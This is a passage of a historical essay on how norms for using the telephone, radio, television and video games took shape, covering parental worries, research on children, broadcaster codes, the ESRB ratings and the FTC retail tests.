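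By the 1920s the worry had shifted from strangers to friendships. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's society, discussed whether the telephone might "break up home life and the old practice of visiting friends". Fischer concluded that the pessimists were wrong and that the telephone became a "technology of sociability", which people used more to keep up with one another than to avoid meeting.

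One figure in MacDougall's article supports his argument. As late as 1935, AT&T estimated that fewer than 1.5% of calls crossed a state line, so few callers can have been replacing their neighbours with distant friends. A local call could still have replaced a visit, but the evidence on that is thinner. Smithsonian magazine reports that studies by the middle of the century found no sign that the telephone had eroded social contact, and that in some of them people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. But telephone owners tended to be better off and may well have already had more friends to write to. It is fairly safe to say that researchers looked for serious damage and did not find it, but it is harder to tell whether calling made people more sociable.

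### The four dates

The norm to be dated here is that people may telephone for company as well as for business, as long as they observe basic manners. In 1900 the United States had a little over a million telephones and some 16 million households, so fewer than a quarter of households could have had one, even if every telephone had been in a home. About a third had one by 1920, so the telephone probably reached a mass public around 1910, give or take five years.

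| Date | American households | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | about 1910 | 0 |
| First rule | 1901 or earlier | about 10 before |
| Majority agreement | about 1920 to 1930 | 10 to 20 |
| Settled practice | about 1930 to 1940 | 20 to 30 |

The third row relies on Post's change of mind and the companies' change of advertising, and no poll supports it. The evidence for the last row is somewhat stronger, because by then the rule's most powerful opponent was paying to promote it. If we count from 1876 instead, the norm took more than fifty years to settle.

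Most households had no telephone when these norms formed. The share with one reached about 42% in 1929, fell during the Depression and was still below that level in 1940. In 1960 about one household in five still had no telephone, and in Mississippi the figure was 55%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*. By the time those families got telephones, earlier subscribers had worked out how to start a call and whether it was acceptable to ring a friend for a chat, and schools were teaching the answers to children.

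The companies' rule that calls should be short and serious was the only widely published limit on telephone use. Page's comment suggests that many people agreed with this rule but broke it. No general limit on talking replaced it.

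## Radio, 1920 to 1950

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and radio spread much faster than the telephone had. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940 (Dennis, *Chills and thrills*, 1998, cited in Orben). Much of this growth came during the Depression, when many families were giving up their telephones. Telephone service came with a regular bill, but a radio, once bought, cost little more than the electricity to run it.

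The 1930 census found a radio in about 40% of American homes, so the share probably passed a quarter around 1928, some eight years after broadcasting began. The telephone took more than thirty years to reach a quarter of homes. The census is a better guide than counts of sets, which overstate the number of homes with a radio. By 1940 the United States had more sets than households. In New York, about nine households in ten had a radio by 1936.

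Radio raised fewer questions of manners than the telephone because listeners couldn't be rude to an announcer who couldn't hear them. Public debate was mostly about children, and more about what they heard than how long they listened.

### An intruder in the home

Broadcasters were proud of how easily they got into people's homes. Hartmann quotes NBC's president, who told advertisers in 1929 that radio entered the home "without a knock at the door", and a Westinghouse executive, who wrote in 1931 that it gave businessmen "a latchkey to nearly every home". This easy access was what many parents disliked about radio.

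Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, described parents' fears in her 1935 essay "Radio and the Child". She observed that films, cars, telephones, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had each found parents "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". This was the cycle of alarm that Orben named in 2020. But Gruenberg thought radio was worse in some respects, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Her colleague Josette Frank added in 1939 that, whatever parents did at home, a child could hear the radio across the street or in the corner drugstore.

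Hartmann is sceptical of such claims, since critics have called each new medium uniquely invasive. Frank's point is still good. If a child could hear *The Shadow*, a popular crime drama, at a friend's house, one family's restraint achieved little unless other families joined in. A social norm would have helped in that kind of situation.

The mothers who led the protests said that evening programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar", according to Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers*. Parents described nightmares, nail-biting and trembling. Many particularly objected to serials, because a story that stopped at a moment of danger stayed in a child's mind until the next instalment. In Gruenberg's essay, one father said he preferred a child star singing "adult hotsy-totsy songs", since those didn't leave a character in mortal danger.

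### What the research could show

Early research mostly measured what children listened to and for how long. Eisenberg (1936), in *Children and radio programs*, studied more than three thousand children in the New York area. Children in New York homes with a radio listened for between one and three hours a day in 1936, and *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) mentions several studies elsewhere in the country that found an average of two to three hours. It also cites limited evidence that children from richer and poorer homes listened for equally long and had the same favourites.

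Showing harm was much harder. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed most were more nervous and fearful, had more trouble eating and sleeping, and were in worse general health.

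Comparing heavy and light consumers can't show that the dramas caused any of this. Nervous children may have been drawn to thrillers, and children who slept badly had more time to hear them. Parents who were lax about programmes may also have been lax about meals and bedtimes. To rule these explanations out, Preston would have needed to observe children before they took up thrillers, or to have some children stop and see whether they improved.

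Her claim about addiction is no stronger. She described a habit that was very hard to break however much a child dreaded the after-effects, but that description fits much of any horror audience. She also studied films and radio together, so it is hard to know how much radio contributed.

Other researchers measured physical responses to radio. In a 1939 experiment that Hartmann describes, John DeBoer recorded children's pulse, blood pressure, breathing and skin response as they listened. Some children's pulses jumped from 80 to 130 beats a minute, and DeBoer thought it safe to assume that regular listening would injure them, though a game of tag has the same effect on a pulse. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Louis Berg drew broader conclusions from less evidence. He listened to a lot of soap opera, recorded his own pulse and blood pressure, and combined the results with his impressions of his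 female patients. He diagnosed a "fatigue syndrome" that included vertigo, insomnia and all sorts of phobias.

Most experts quoted in newspapers and magazines were calmer. Dennis found that they generally considered thrillers harmless for most listeners and perhaps beneficial, because psychoanalytic theory held that a frightening story could release emotions safely. Neither side had much research to support its view, and few psychologists took an interest in the question until television arrived. Parents who wanted guidance in the 1930s therefore got confident but conflicting claims.

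### Ratings, network rules and limits at home

Mothers in Scarsdale, a suburb of New York, judged children's radio without waiting for scientific evidence. They had asked doctors for a public statement but, by the mothers' account, the doctors declined for fear of controversy. In February 1933 a committee from the local women's club and a parent-teacher association announced its ratings of 42 programmes that children could hear between 4:45 and 9 p.m. It rated most of them poor or very poor, including *Uncle Don*, which offered improving songs and stories for very young children. The only five it rated excellent dealt with news or history. The children also voted, and disagreed with their mothers about almost everything.

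Two years later CBS gave the club fifteen minutes of airtime to show what it wanted instead. Its historical play, *Westchester Cowboys*, got a polite but muted reception, and some of the club's members may not have liked it. Programmes that parents approved of generally had trouble surviving. One committee checked its list of recommended children's programmes after a year and found that all but one had gone off the air.

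National groups had more success with the networks. The Women's National Radio Committee, which claimed 17 million members through its affiliated organisations in 1935, published reviews that named the programmes it disliked. That spring Anning Prall, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compared radio thrillers to dime novels and told broadcasters to take more care. He didn't ask for new laws. As Abendpost's *Radio Programs* (1935) pointed out, the FCC could already refuse to renew a station's licence.

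CBS was the first major network to respond. Its new policies banned what the trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1935) called "improper stimulation of juvenile emotions" in children's programmes. They also covered adult taste, and *Time* reported that CBS would take no more advertising for laxatives, depilatories or deodorants. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Code* (1939) then committed the industry to regular consultation with parent and child-study groups, and ruled out advertisements that would encourage children to do anything socially dangerous.

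These rules applied to broadcasters, and children got round them by listening to thrillers meant for adults. Producers toned down their cliffhangers and turned several serials into complete half-hour episodes, according to Frank's *Comics, Radio, Movies—and Children*, a guide for parents from March 1949. Some parents still found the programmes too exciting, while children complained that they weren't exciting enough. By 1949 more children were listening to *The Shadow* than to any programme made for them. One network tried to fix this by banning crime and mystery programmes before 9 p.m. Eastern time, but Frank noted that this would keep them from young listeners in only one time zone. John Hutchens, radio editor of the New York Times, had already concluded in 1943 that the reformers had defeated their own purposes, except in raising standards for children's shows.

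A few producers tried to make horror that would satisfy children without upsetting their parents. *House of Mystery*, which ran from 1945 to 1949, was one such attempt, according to *Therapeutic Horror*, a study of the series.

Frank's guide also shows what experts were advising parents to do at home by the end of the period. She told them to listen with their children, discuss the programmes, and put homework and chores first. If a programme upset a child, the parent could suggest skipping it for a while. She thought that general bans on listening would fail and that no limit could suit all children at all times. Her advice was sensible, but it didn't give families a common standard to expect of one another. A mother who followed it might allow as much listening, perhaps three hours a day, as one who had never thought about the matter.

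She was not a neutral judge. *Therapeutic Horror* credits her and the producer Robert Maxwell with the success of the *Superman* radio serial, which her guide praises for championing minorities. Lyman Bryson, an educator who advised CBS, read the guide before publication and liked it, but thought it somewhat understated the damage such entertainment could do.

### The Martian broadcast

On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's dramatisation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. For much of the first half, invented news bulletins interrupted a programme of dance music to report that Martians had landed in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers described a nation in panic. Critics of children's radio took this as support for their cause. Hartmann quotes one who wrote that many small children had been suffering similar terror, "in smaller doses, perhaps", every week or even every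 night.

The episode is a good test of media literacy, since listeners had to tell a play from the news. The test was hard because a month earlier, during the Munich crisis, networks had repeatedly interrupted programmes with real bulletins about a possible war in Europe. Radio also routinely mixed news with drama, and one of the five programmes that the Scarsdale mothers had rated excellent was called *Dramatized News Events*.

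The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril published the standard study, *The Invasion from Mars*, in 1940. He estimated that about six million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for news, and 1.2 million of those were frightened or disturbed. People who tuned in late and missed the introduction were much more likely to believe it.

Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people in detail. Some listeners noticed that events in the story were moving impossibly fast, or checked another station or the newspaper listings, and realised that it was a play. Others checked and came to the wrong conclusion. One saw a street full of cars and decided that people were fleeing, while another saw no cars and supposed that the roads had been destroyed. Both looked for evidence, but whatever they saw on the street would have fitted the story.

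More than 100 of the 135 people interviewed for Cantril's study were included because the broadcast had upset them, so the interviews can show how people were taken in but not how many were. The national estimate relied on a poll taken some weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported the panic. Cantril's "frightened or disturbed" category was also broad, and many of the people in it probably only worried.

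Later historians, including W. Joseph Campbell, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. A ratings company was telephoning households during the broadcast, and only about 2% of those it reached said they were listening to the play. A ventriloquist on NBC was far more popular. Newspapers built much of their coverage from scattered anecdotes, and they had a motive to make radio look irresponsible because it was taking their advertisers. A. Brad Schwartz, who read the letters that listeners sent to Welles and the FCC, found that some had been terrified but that very few had fled. It seems that most listeners recognized the play as fiction and that many of those who didn't had missed the opening announcement.

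After its 1938 broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, CBS quickly promised not to use simulated news in a drama again where it might cause immediate alarm. The FCC took no formal action. NBC's *Broadcasting in the Public Interest* (1939) had separate policies for news and children's programmes. A rule against fake bulletins was easy to introduce because a handful of companies controlled national broadcasting and all of them wanted to avoid regulation. The rule protected even listeners who had not learned to check what they heard.

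### The four dates

The rule to be dated is that parents should choose what their children listen to and keep frightening programmes from the sensitive ones.

| Date | American households | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | about 1928 | 0 |
| First rule | 1933 | 5 |
| Majority agreement | unknown | unknown |
| Settled practice | not by 1950 | more than 22 |

The first rule is the best documented, since several national magazines and the New York Times covered the Scarsdale ratings. The surviving evidence does not establish majority agreement. Frank mentions polls in which the programme parents most disapproved of was almost always the one children liked best. Those polls measured dislike of particular programmes, and a parent could dislike *The Shadow* without accepting or enforcing any rule about it.

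Norms for using radio were clearly still unsettled in 1949. Frank expected people to accept radio, comics and films "sooner or later," as they had accepted books, so she thought they had not done so yet. *Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth* (Otago Daily Times, 1950) reported that in April 1950 a Melbourne dentist was still blaming radio serials for bad teeth, claiming that jangled nerves stunted the teeth's growth.

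By then the worry had begun to shift to television. Frank gave it a chapter of her guide and warned that the problems it raised for parents were, or soon would be, "twice as compelling". Police in Hoboken, New Jersey, had recently cracked down on saloon-keepers who cleared out their regular customers from five to six so that children could come in and watch. Hayes Anderson shows in a thesis on the radio and television codes that broadcasters reused parts of the first for the Television Code of March 1952. The thrillers soon moved to television, and by the early 1960s the American networks had given up almost all radio drama.

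This displacement complicates the last date. Radio is more accurately described as an unfinished case, in which the argument moved to another medium after about two decades. Once nobody was campaigning against radio thrillers, the rule could count as settled in the sense that nobody seriously disputed it. But parents had not come to agree on it, and their children were now watching the same kind of story on a screen.

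As with the telephone, Hartmann thinks some of the old fear remained. She points to the long-lived legend of a children's radio host whose contempt for his young listeners is accidentally broadcast, and to American rules on broadcast "indecency", which she traces to such stories. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that the worry about radio vanished, but it doesn't show that parents kept arguing with their children about evening serials. Her history suggests that television made a big difference, since between 1933 and 1948 people repeatedly declared children's radio under control, and each time somebody soon raised the alarm again.

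## Television, 1946 to 2010

Television inherited radio's thrillers, young audience and most of its critics, and it spread faster than any of the earlier media. At the end of 1946, one American home in a thousand had a set. A quarter had one at the end of 1950 and more than half did two years later, according to the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations*. Radio had taken about eight years to reach a quarter of homes. Parents were the most worried about television and also the quickest to buy it. Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, reported that in the early years homes with children under twelve were almost twice as likely to own a set as childless homes.

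Britain was about four years behind. Households needed a licence for a set, so the licence counts in Terra Media's *UK television licences* show how television spread, though they miss people who didn't pay. In 1949 the BBC's director general forecast two million licences by 1955, but the actual figure was 4.5 million, according to Terra Media's *UK television licence forecast 1949* (2004).

| Year | US homes with television | British licences | Rough share of British homes |
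|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.5% | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| 1950 | 25% | 344,000 | 2% |
| 1952 | 53% | 1.4 million | 10% |
| 1955 | 65% | 4.5 million | 30% |
| 1960 | 87% | 10.5 million | under 70% |
| 1970 | 95% | 15.9 million | over 90% |

The American figures up to 1952 are the museum's estimates for the end of each year. The later ones are from the ratings company Nielsen, published in TVB's *National TV Household Penetration Trends* (2022). Nielsen's figure for 1950 is only 9%, probably because it counted early in the year. The British shares up to 1960 are based on about 15 million homes, the number in 1954. The last British share is from a market survey that AMSR describes.

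### What the studies compared

Researchers needed children without television to compare with those who had it, and such children were becoming rare in the United States. Britain still had many in 1954, when the BBC suggested that the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, fund an independent inquiry. *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958) reported the results.

The researchers tested 4,500 children aged 10 to 11 or 13 to 14 in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They paired each child who had television at home with one who did not, of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class, and usually from the same classroom. This left 1,854 matched children. But families who bought a set early might already have been different, so the team also tested 2,200 children in Norwich, where a new transmitter was about to open and hardly any family had a set. A year later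 they compared the children whose families had since acquired one with matched children whose families had not, 370 in all.

The Norwich study found that children whose families were about to buy a television already went to Sunday school less regularly than other children. This finding prevented at least one mistake in interpreting the main survey, where less regular attendance among children with television looked like an effect of watching.

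Himmelweit and colleagues found that children with television watched for just under two hours a day. They made time for it mainly by listening to less radio and, if they were younger, going to the cinema less. They read fewer books at first but caught up after a few years. On average they went to bed at most twenty minutes later. Half the teachers surveyed listed morning tiredness among television's three main effects, yet the viewers were no more tired than their classmates. They were also no more aggressive or passive. There were small effects on outlook. For example, viewers had more ambitious job hopes, and teenage girls with television worried more about growing up and marrying.

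They concluded that the public worried too much about how long children watched and too little about what they watched. This seems right for the children they studied, but those children could receive only the BBC. When a commercial channel became available, children watched for about as long as before but switched to their favourite programmes, and the child audience for information programmes fell from 48% to 13%. The finding on aggression therefore comes from a milder schedule than the one most children had later. The team also said that research was still needed on very young children.

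The American broadcasting industry liked the book. In 1961 the industry's Television Information Office reprinted the opening chapters, along with a newspaper columnist's praise for their "sound common sense".

Schramm and colleagues carried out eleven studies between 1958 and 1960, covering 5,991 students and 1,958 parents in ten North American communities. They could not find a suitable American town without television, so they compared two Canadian towns, one with it and one without. They thought that most television did most children neither much harm nor much good, and likened it to a cafeteria from which children took what they wanted. This explains well why the same programme affects two children differently, but less well what a child can choose when, as they admitted, much of what is on offer is fantasy and violence.

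Children's use of a new medium in its first months can be a misleading guide to their later habits. In the winter of 1950–51, the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby interviewed 332 mothers in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Children with television went to bed about 25 minutes later on weekdays than children without it, and 54% of teenagers with television did no weekday homework, compared with 43% of similar teenagers without it. But television was still a novelty when Maccoby did her interviews. Schramm and colleagues estimated that children typically watched for three and a half hours on a weekday when a set first arrived, then settled down to about two and a half.

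By the late 1960s the American debate about television was mainly about violence. A federal task force concluded that violent television was a major contributor to violent behaviour. Orben objects that the task force lacked good evidence and that earlier studies, including the one by Himmelweit and colleagues, had suggested otherwise. The first objection is fair, but Himmelweit's study of English children watching the BBC in 1955 is weak evidence about American children watching three commercial networks in 1968.

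The US Surgeon General, the government's chief doctor, then appointed a committee to sponsor new research. In 1972 it reported tentative signs that watching violence caused aggression, but only in some circumstances and only in some children, mainly those already inclined to it. In one of its studies, researchers followed children in rural New York State for ten years. Boys who preferred violent programmes at about eight were more aggressive at about eighteen, but girls were not. Aggression at eighteen can't have caused a preference at eight, but something else, such as a rough upbringing, could have caused both. Critics distrusted the committee because broadcasters had been allowed to veto seven researchers proposed as members.

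The Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams came closest to a true experiment. Her team studied a town in British Columbia, which they called Notel, that had no television because its valley had poor reception. They took measurements there in 1973, just before the town got one channel, and again two years later, and did the same in two similar towns that already had television. Notel's children were at first better than children in the other towns at thinking up uses for ordinary objects. After television arrived, they lost that advantage, and people in Notel took less part in sports and community events. Playground observers also recorded more hitting and verbal aggression than before, with no comparable rise in the other towns.

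Notel's families had not chosen to be without television, so the study avoids the problem that Himmelweit's team met in the main survey. But the study was small. It compared single towns, where much else might have changed between 1973 and 1975, and observers followed only about fifteen children in each. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman also pointed out that before television came, Notel's children were no less aggressive than the others, though they should have been if television made children aggressive. The results for community life seem more convincing, since people who stay home to watch television can't go to a dance that evening.

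### Broadcasters' rules, from the bedtime hour to the V-chip

The earliest British rule, known as the toddlers' truce, applied to broadcasting and required nothing of parents. In the years after the war, BBC television went off the air between six and seven in the evening so that parents could persuade small children that it had finished for the night, according to the communications regulator Ofcom. The break also saved the BBC money (Maume, 2014, *Days like these*).

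Commercial television, which began in September 1955, lost an hour of advertising to the truce every weekday. Some politicians had opposed the truce even earlier. In January 1955 an MP asked for an assurance that the government would not impose this "bedtime hour" on the new channel, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1955). The government did impose it, then announced in December 1956 that it would drop the rule.

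The House of Lords debate in Hansard (1956) records the reasons for the decision. Lord Chesham, for the government, said that broadcasters had already used the hour for sport on about three weekday evenings in five that summer, and that nobody had complained. He said it was time to place "a little reliance" on parental responsibility. Earl Jowitt asked for an official paper advising grandparents on how to get children happily to bed with the television still on. Lord Lucas of Chilworth claimed that the decision had worried all the country's parents, and pressed Chesham to say who had proposed it. The proposal had come from the Independent Television Authority, which oversaw the commercial channel.

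The closedown ended on 16 February 1957, when the BBC filled the hour with a new programme, *Six-Five Special*. The rule had applied in every home with a set, but it gave parents no practice in switching the set off themselves, and it lasted only seventeen months once a broadcaster could make money from the hour. Himmelweit and colleagues thought the change might affect homework and called for a repeat of their inquiry.

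British reformers then turned to programme content. In 1959 an MP suggested labelling early-evening programmes U, A or X, as cinema films were (Hansard, 1959). When a committee urged further precautions a year later, the responsible minister replied that he agreed with broadcasters that children's needs shouldn't determine what was shown at peak hours (Hansard, 1960).

In 1975, under pressure from Congress and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American networks and their trade association agreed to keep the first hour of the evening's network programmes, known as the family hour, suitable for the whole family. Writers and producers sued. In November 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled that the FCC had violated the constitutional right to free speech by pressing broadcasters to adopt the policy. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 1979, saying the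 complaint should have gone to the FCC first, but by then the family hour had lost its force.

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress required manufacturers to put a V-chip, which let parents block programmes according to their rating, in new sets with screens of thirteen inches or more. Every new set had one by 2000. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research charity, about 7% of parents had used a V-chip in 2001 and about 15% in 2004. Many owners didn't know their set had one. To use it, a parent had to learn the ratings, find the menu and choose a password, and a child could still watch an older set in another room.

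### What doctors advised

In 1990 the American Academy of Pediatrics told its members to recommend limiting children to one to two hours of television a day, and in 1999 it said that children under two should not watch at all. Following this advice didn't depend on broadcasters or equipment.

The second rule had little direct evidence behind it, because the large studies had concentrated on schoolchildren. The Academy reasoned mainly from what was known about babies' need for contact with people. Some doctors thought it was a mistake to wait for better evidence. Orben quotes a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* that warned against minimising television's effects just because the research was not statistically conclusive. That is a reasonable argument for caution, since a baby loses little by missing television, but it does little to justify any particular age or number of hours.

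Many parents did not follow the advice. In Kaiser's 2003 survey of families with children under six, about four in ten children under two watched television every day, and about a quarter had a set in the bedroom. The Academy repeated the advice in 2011. In 2016 it made an exception for video calls, allowed some good programmes from about eighteen months if a parent watched too, and suggested a limit of an hour a day for children aged two to five. By 2026 it put more weight on what children watched, and on what viewing displaced, than on hours.

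Parents who had closely followed the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics since 1999 would have changed their rule at least twice, although the needs of two-year-olds had stayed the same.

### What families did

Himmelweit and colleagues declined to recommend a limit on viewing hours because too much depended on the child. They reported that many homes already had useful rules, such as no television until homework was done or none after a certain hour. They advised parents to talk about programmes with their children, watch with the younger ones, explain production tricks and not use television as a reward or punishment. They also found little effective control of viewing. About two-thirds of the children said the set stayed on all evening, in middle-class and working-class homes alike.

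An early British survey found that television had little effect on mealtimes because the evening's programmes didn't start until 8.30 (Picturegoing's *An Enquiry into Television Viewing*). Half a century later, in 2009, Kaiser surveyed about 2,000 Americans aged 8 to 18. About 64% said the television was usually on during meals, and 45% said it was on most of the time even when nobody was watching. About 71% had a set in their bedroom, and only 28% said their parents had rules about how long they could watch.

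Cheaper sets explain part of this. The United States had 248 million sets in 2001, according to the Census Bureau, or more than two per home. When a family had one set in the living room, everyone could see what a child was watching and for how long. A set in the bedroom removed that supervision, as a small rented novel had.

Viewing time also rose, from a yearly average of about four and a half hours a day per American television home in 1950 to more than eight by 2009, according to Nielsen. It varied by season. The average American television home had its set on for 3.9 hours a day in July 1957 and 6.1 in January, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1957). These figures count hours per home, so extra sets and channels raise them even if no individual watches longer. The US government's time-use survey, in which people account for a whole day, is a better measure of individual viewing.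 In 2010 Americans aged 15 and over spent about 2.7 hours a day watching television, more than on any other leisure activity.

Kaiser found that in 2009 young people watched about four and a half hours of television programmes a day, including on computers and phones. The typical child in Himmelweit's study had watched less than half as much. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different countries and ages and used different methods, but the difference is too large to be due to method alone.

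Researchers call parents' efforts to manage their children's viewing "parental mediation", and usually divide it into restricting, discussing and watching together. Restriction is the easiest to measure. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's 2009 survey, young people whose parents set any limits on media use spent nearly three hours less a day with media than those without limits. The limits probably reduced use, but parents who set them may also have had children who were easier to persuade, or fewer screens at home.

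Discussion seems to help children handle violent content. In a 1999 study of primary school children and their parents, the communication researcher Amy Nathanson found that children whose parents talked critically about violent programmes were less aggressive. Children whose parents watched with them without comment were more aggressive, perhaps because they took their parents' silence as approval. Children whose parents were very lax or very strict about viewing were also more aggressive. These are correlations, and a parent might become strict because a child is already aggressive. But Nathanson and Joanne Cantor also ran an experiment in which they asked some children to think about the feelings of the victim in a violent cartoon. Boys became more aggressive after watching the cartoon unless they received this instruction. This is good evidence that a simple comment can change how a child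 takes in a programme, at least for a few minutes.

Discussing programs with children teaches them media literacy, and it still works when they watch at a friend's house. But it takes more of a parent's time than any other method, and Himmelweit and colleagues noted that television's main attraction for busy parents was that it kept children quiet.

### The four dates

The norm to be dated is that parents should limit how much television children watch and choose what they see.

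| Date | American households | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | end of 1950 | 0 |
| First rule | about 1949 to 1958 | from 1 before to 8 after |
| Majority agreement | 2007 at the latest | 57 or fewer |
| Settled practice | not by 2010 | more than 59 |

The first rule dates from between 1949, when Frank published a guide mostly about radio, and 1958, when the English advice appeared. American paediatricians set a numerical limit only in 1990. The date for majority agreement relies on a 2007 Kaiser survey in which about two-thirds of parents said they closely monitored their children's media use. But most people had probably accepted the rule decades earlier, since hardly anyone argued in public that children should watch whatever they liked for as long as they liked.

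The last entry is the best supported. Kaiser's 2009 survey found that fewer than three in ten homes had rules about viewing time, so the norm was still unsettled. It was also still in dispute, with parents, doctors and broadcasters disagreeing about the number of hours, the right age to start and who should be responsible.

Viewing habits settled quickly. Himmelweit and colleagues found that children fell into a routine within three months of getting a set, and that those who had owned one for more than three years watched only two hours a week less than newcomers. Generational turnover did not produce restraint either. By 2009 most parents of schoolchildren had grown up with television, and they put more sets in their children's bedrooms than their own parents had.

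## Video games, 1972 to 2026

The first home video game console and *Pong*, the arcade game that made Atari famous, both came out in 1972. Critics complained that video games were violent, as earlier critics had said of radio thrillers, and that children spent too long on them, as earlier critics had said of television. Americans eventually settled on a rule about content, and a government agency measured its progress for twelve years, but they have had much less success with hours. Part of the reason for the difference is that a child could switch on a television alone but usually had to get a game from someone who could refuse, such as an arcade owner or a shop assistant.

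### From *Death Race* to the arcade bans

In Exidy's 1976 game *Death Race*, players drove over stick figures called gremlins, which turned into gravestones. Exidy took the title, without permission, from *Death Race 2000*, a film in which drivers score points by killing pedestrians. Kocurek's *The Agony and the Exidy* describes the outcry over the game as the first moral panic about a video game. After an Associated Press reporter asked whether the game was suitable for children, The New York Times and the television programme *60 Minutes* took up the story. Gerald Driessen, a psychologist at the National Safety Council, argued that games were worse than television because the player was "no longer just a spectator". He doubted that most players would drive at people, but worried that one in a thousand or one in a million might.

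Exidy's managers said the coverage had raised sales, and one later claimed that the company built over ten times as many machines as in the first run. Exidy stopped making the game in 1977. That August The New York Times reported that the controversy was over, although children were still playing the machines and there was no agreed rule about what they should play.

Kocurek points out that the arcades of 1976 already had plenty of tank battles and gunfights, and that few people objected to them. She suggests that *Death Race* upset people because its killing didn't belong to any accepted story, such as a war or a western. This explains well why one crude game caused such offence, but it explains less about the next alarm, in the early 1980s, which was mostly about the arcades themselves.

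On 9 November 1982 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, gave a lecture on family violence in Pittsburgh, where someone asked him whether video games led to violence. He said yes, and that anyone could see it from the body language of a child playing one. Atari, which had about 70% of the home market, protested, and Koop retracted the remark the next day, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). He conceded in a statement after the lecture that there was no data to support the idea, as the National Library of Medicine notes. In a note to the lecture in the Library's *Family Violence*, he recalled saying much the same to paediatricians two weeks earlier without any fuss.

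Some towns restricted arcade games without waiting for data. Marshfield, Massachusetts, banned all commercial coin-operated games in 1982. The resident who proposed the ban, a retired narcotics agent, said the games were addictive and that children skipped school and spent unreasonable sums on them. Arcade owners sued, but the state's highest court upheld the ban in June 1983 in *Marshfield Family Skateland, Inc. v. Marshfield*. Residents voted to keep it in 1994 and 2011, then repealed it in 2014 by 203 votes to 175, according to Engadget's *Massachusetts town lifts 32-year ban on arcade games* (2014). Millbury, also in Massachusetts, set a milder rule in 1984, limiting most businesses to three machines each.

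Arcade restrictions applied to places, so they did not affect consoles at home. By 2014 teenagers in Marshfield could play games on their phones anywhere in town, but nearly half of those voting still wanted to keep arcade machines out.

### Hearings and age ratings

The next alarm was also about content. In August 1993 the console maker Sega began labelling its games by age, from GA for general audiences to MA-17, according to Mental Floss. On 9 December Senators Joe Lieberman, Herb Kohl and Byron Dorgan held a hearing and showed clips from the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* and from *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026) notes that recorded violent crime in the United States was then unusually high. Lieberman would have preferred to ban such games but knew that the constitutional right to free speech was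 an obstacle. He told the companies to create a ratings system or expect the government to step in. Broadcasters had faced similar pressure over radio thrillers in 1935.

In 1994 the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Its ratings range from one for small children's games to M ("mature", for people aged 17 and over) and AO (adults only). A publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends footage of the most extreme parts of its game. Three raters then watch the footage independently and recommend a rating.

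Critics objected that the ESRB's raters didn't play the games and that the industry funded the board. The ESRB answered that some games took fifty to a hundred hours to finish, so it would need expert players as raters, and they might judge violence differently from parents. This was a fair answer to the first objection, but it didn't address the funding. The ESRB's own research found that parents agreed with its ratings 82% of the time.

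### The shopping tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested whether shops followed the ratings by sending in children aged 13 to 16 without a parent to try to buy an M-rated game. It ran the same test with music albums that had explicit-content warning labels.

| Test | Children able to buy an M-rated game | Children able to buy a labelled album |
|---|---|---|
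| 2000 | 85% | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% |
| 2005–06 | 42% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | about 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 72% |
| 2010 | 13% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% |

Six years after the ratings began, most shops were ignoring them. Sales to children fell somewhat while the FTC was publishing its first results. In late 2003, game retailers promised not to sell M-rated games to anyone under 17. In November 2005, most of the large retailers joined a council whose members agreed to undercover checks of their shops and helped pay for them. The share of cashiers who asked a child's age rose from 15% in 2000 to 50% in the 2005–06 test.

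The table exaggerates the drop after that test. In 2005–06 the FTC visited 406 shops. The 100 local or regional sellers among them sold the game to a child 63% of the time, compared with 35% for national retailers. Two years later, all 253 attempts listed by the FTC (2008) were at large chains. The fairer comparison is between 35% and 20%, which is still a big drop.

The retailers' promise and the checks probably explain most of this. A general change in how Americans felt about children and violent entertainment can't explain much of it, because the same chains treated other products differently. In 2008 Best Buy turned away 80% of the children who tried to buy an M-rated game, but only 47% of those who tried to buy an album with a parental advisory label and 17% of those who tried to buy an unrated version of an R-rated film.

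Cashiers who ask for proof of age because their employer might be watching are following company policy, which isn't a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The retailers' own behaviour comes closer, since each gave up some sales, presumably on the understanding that its competitors would too.

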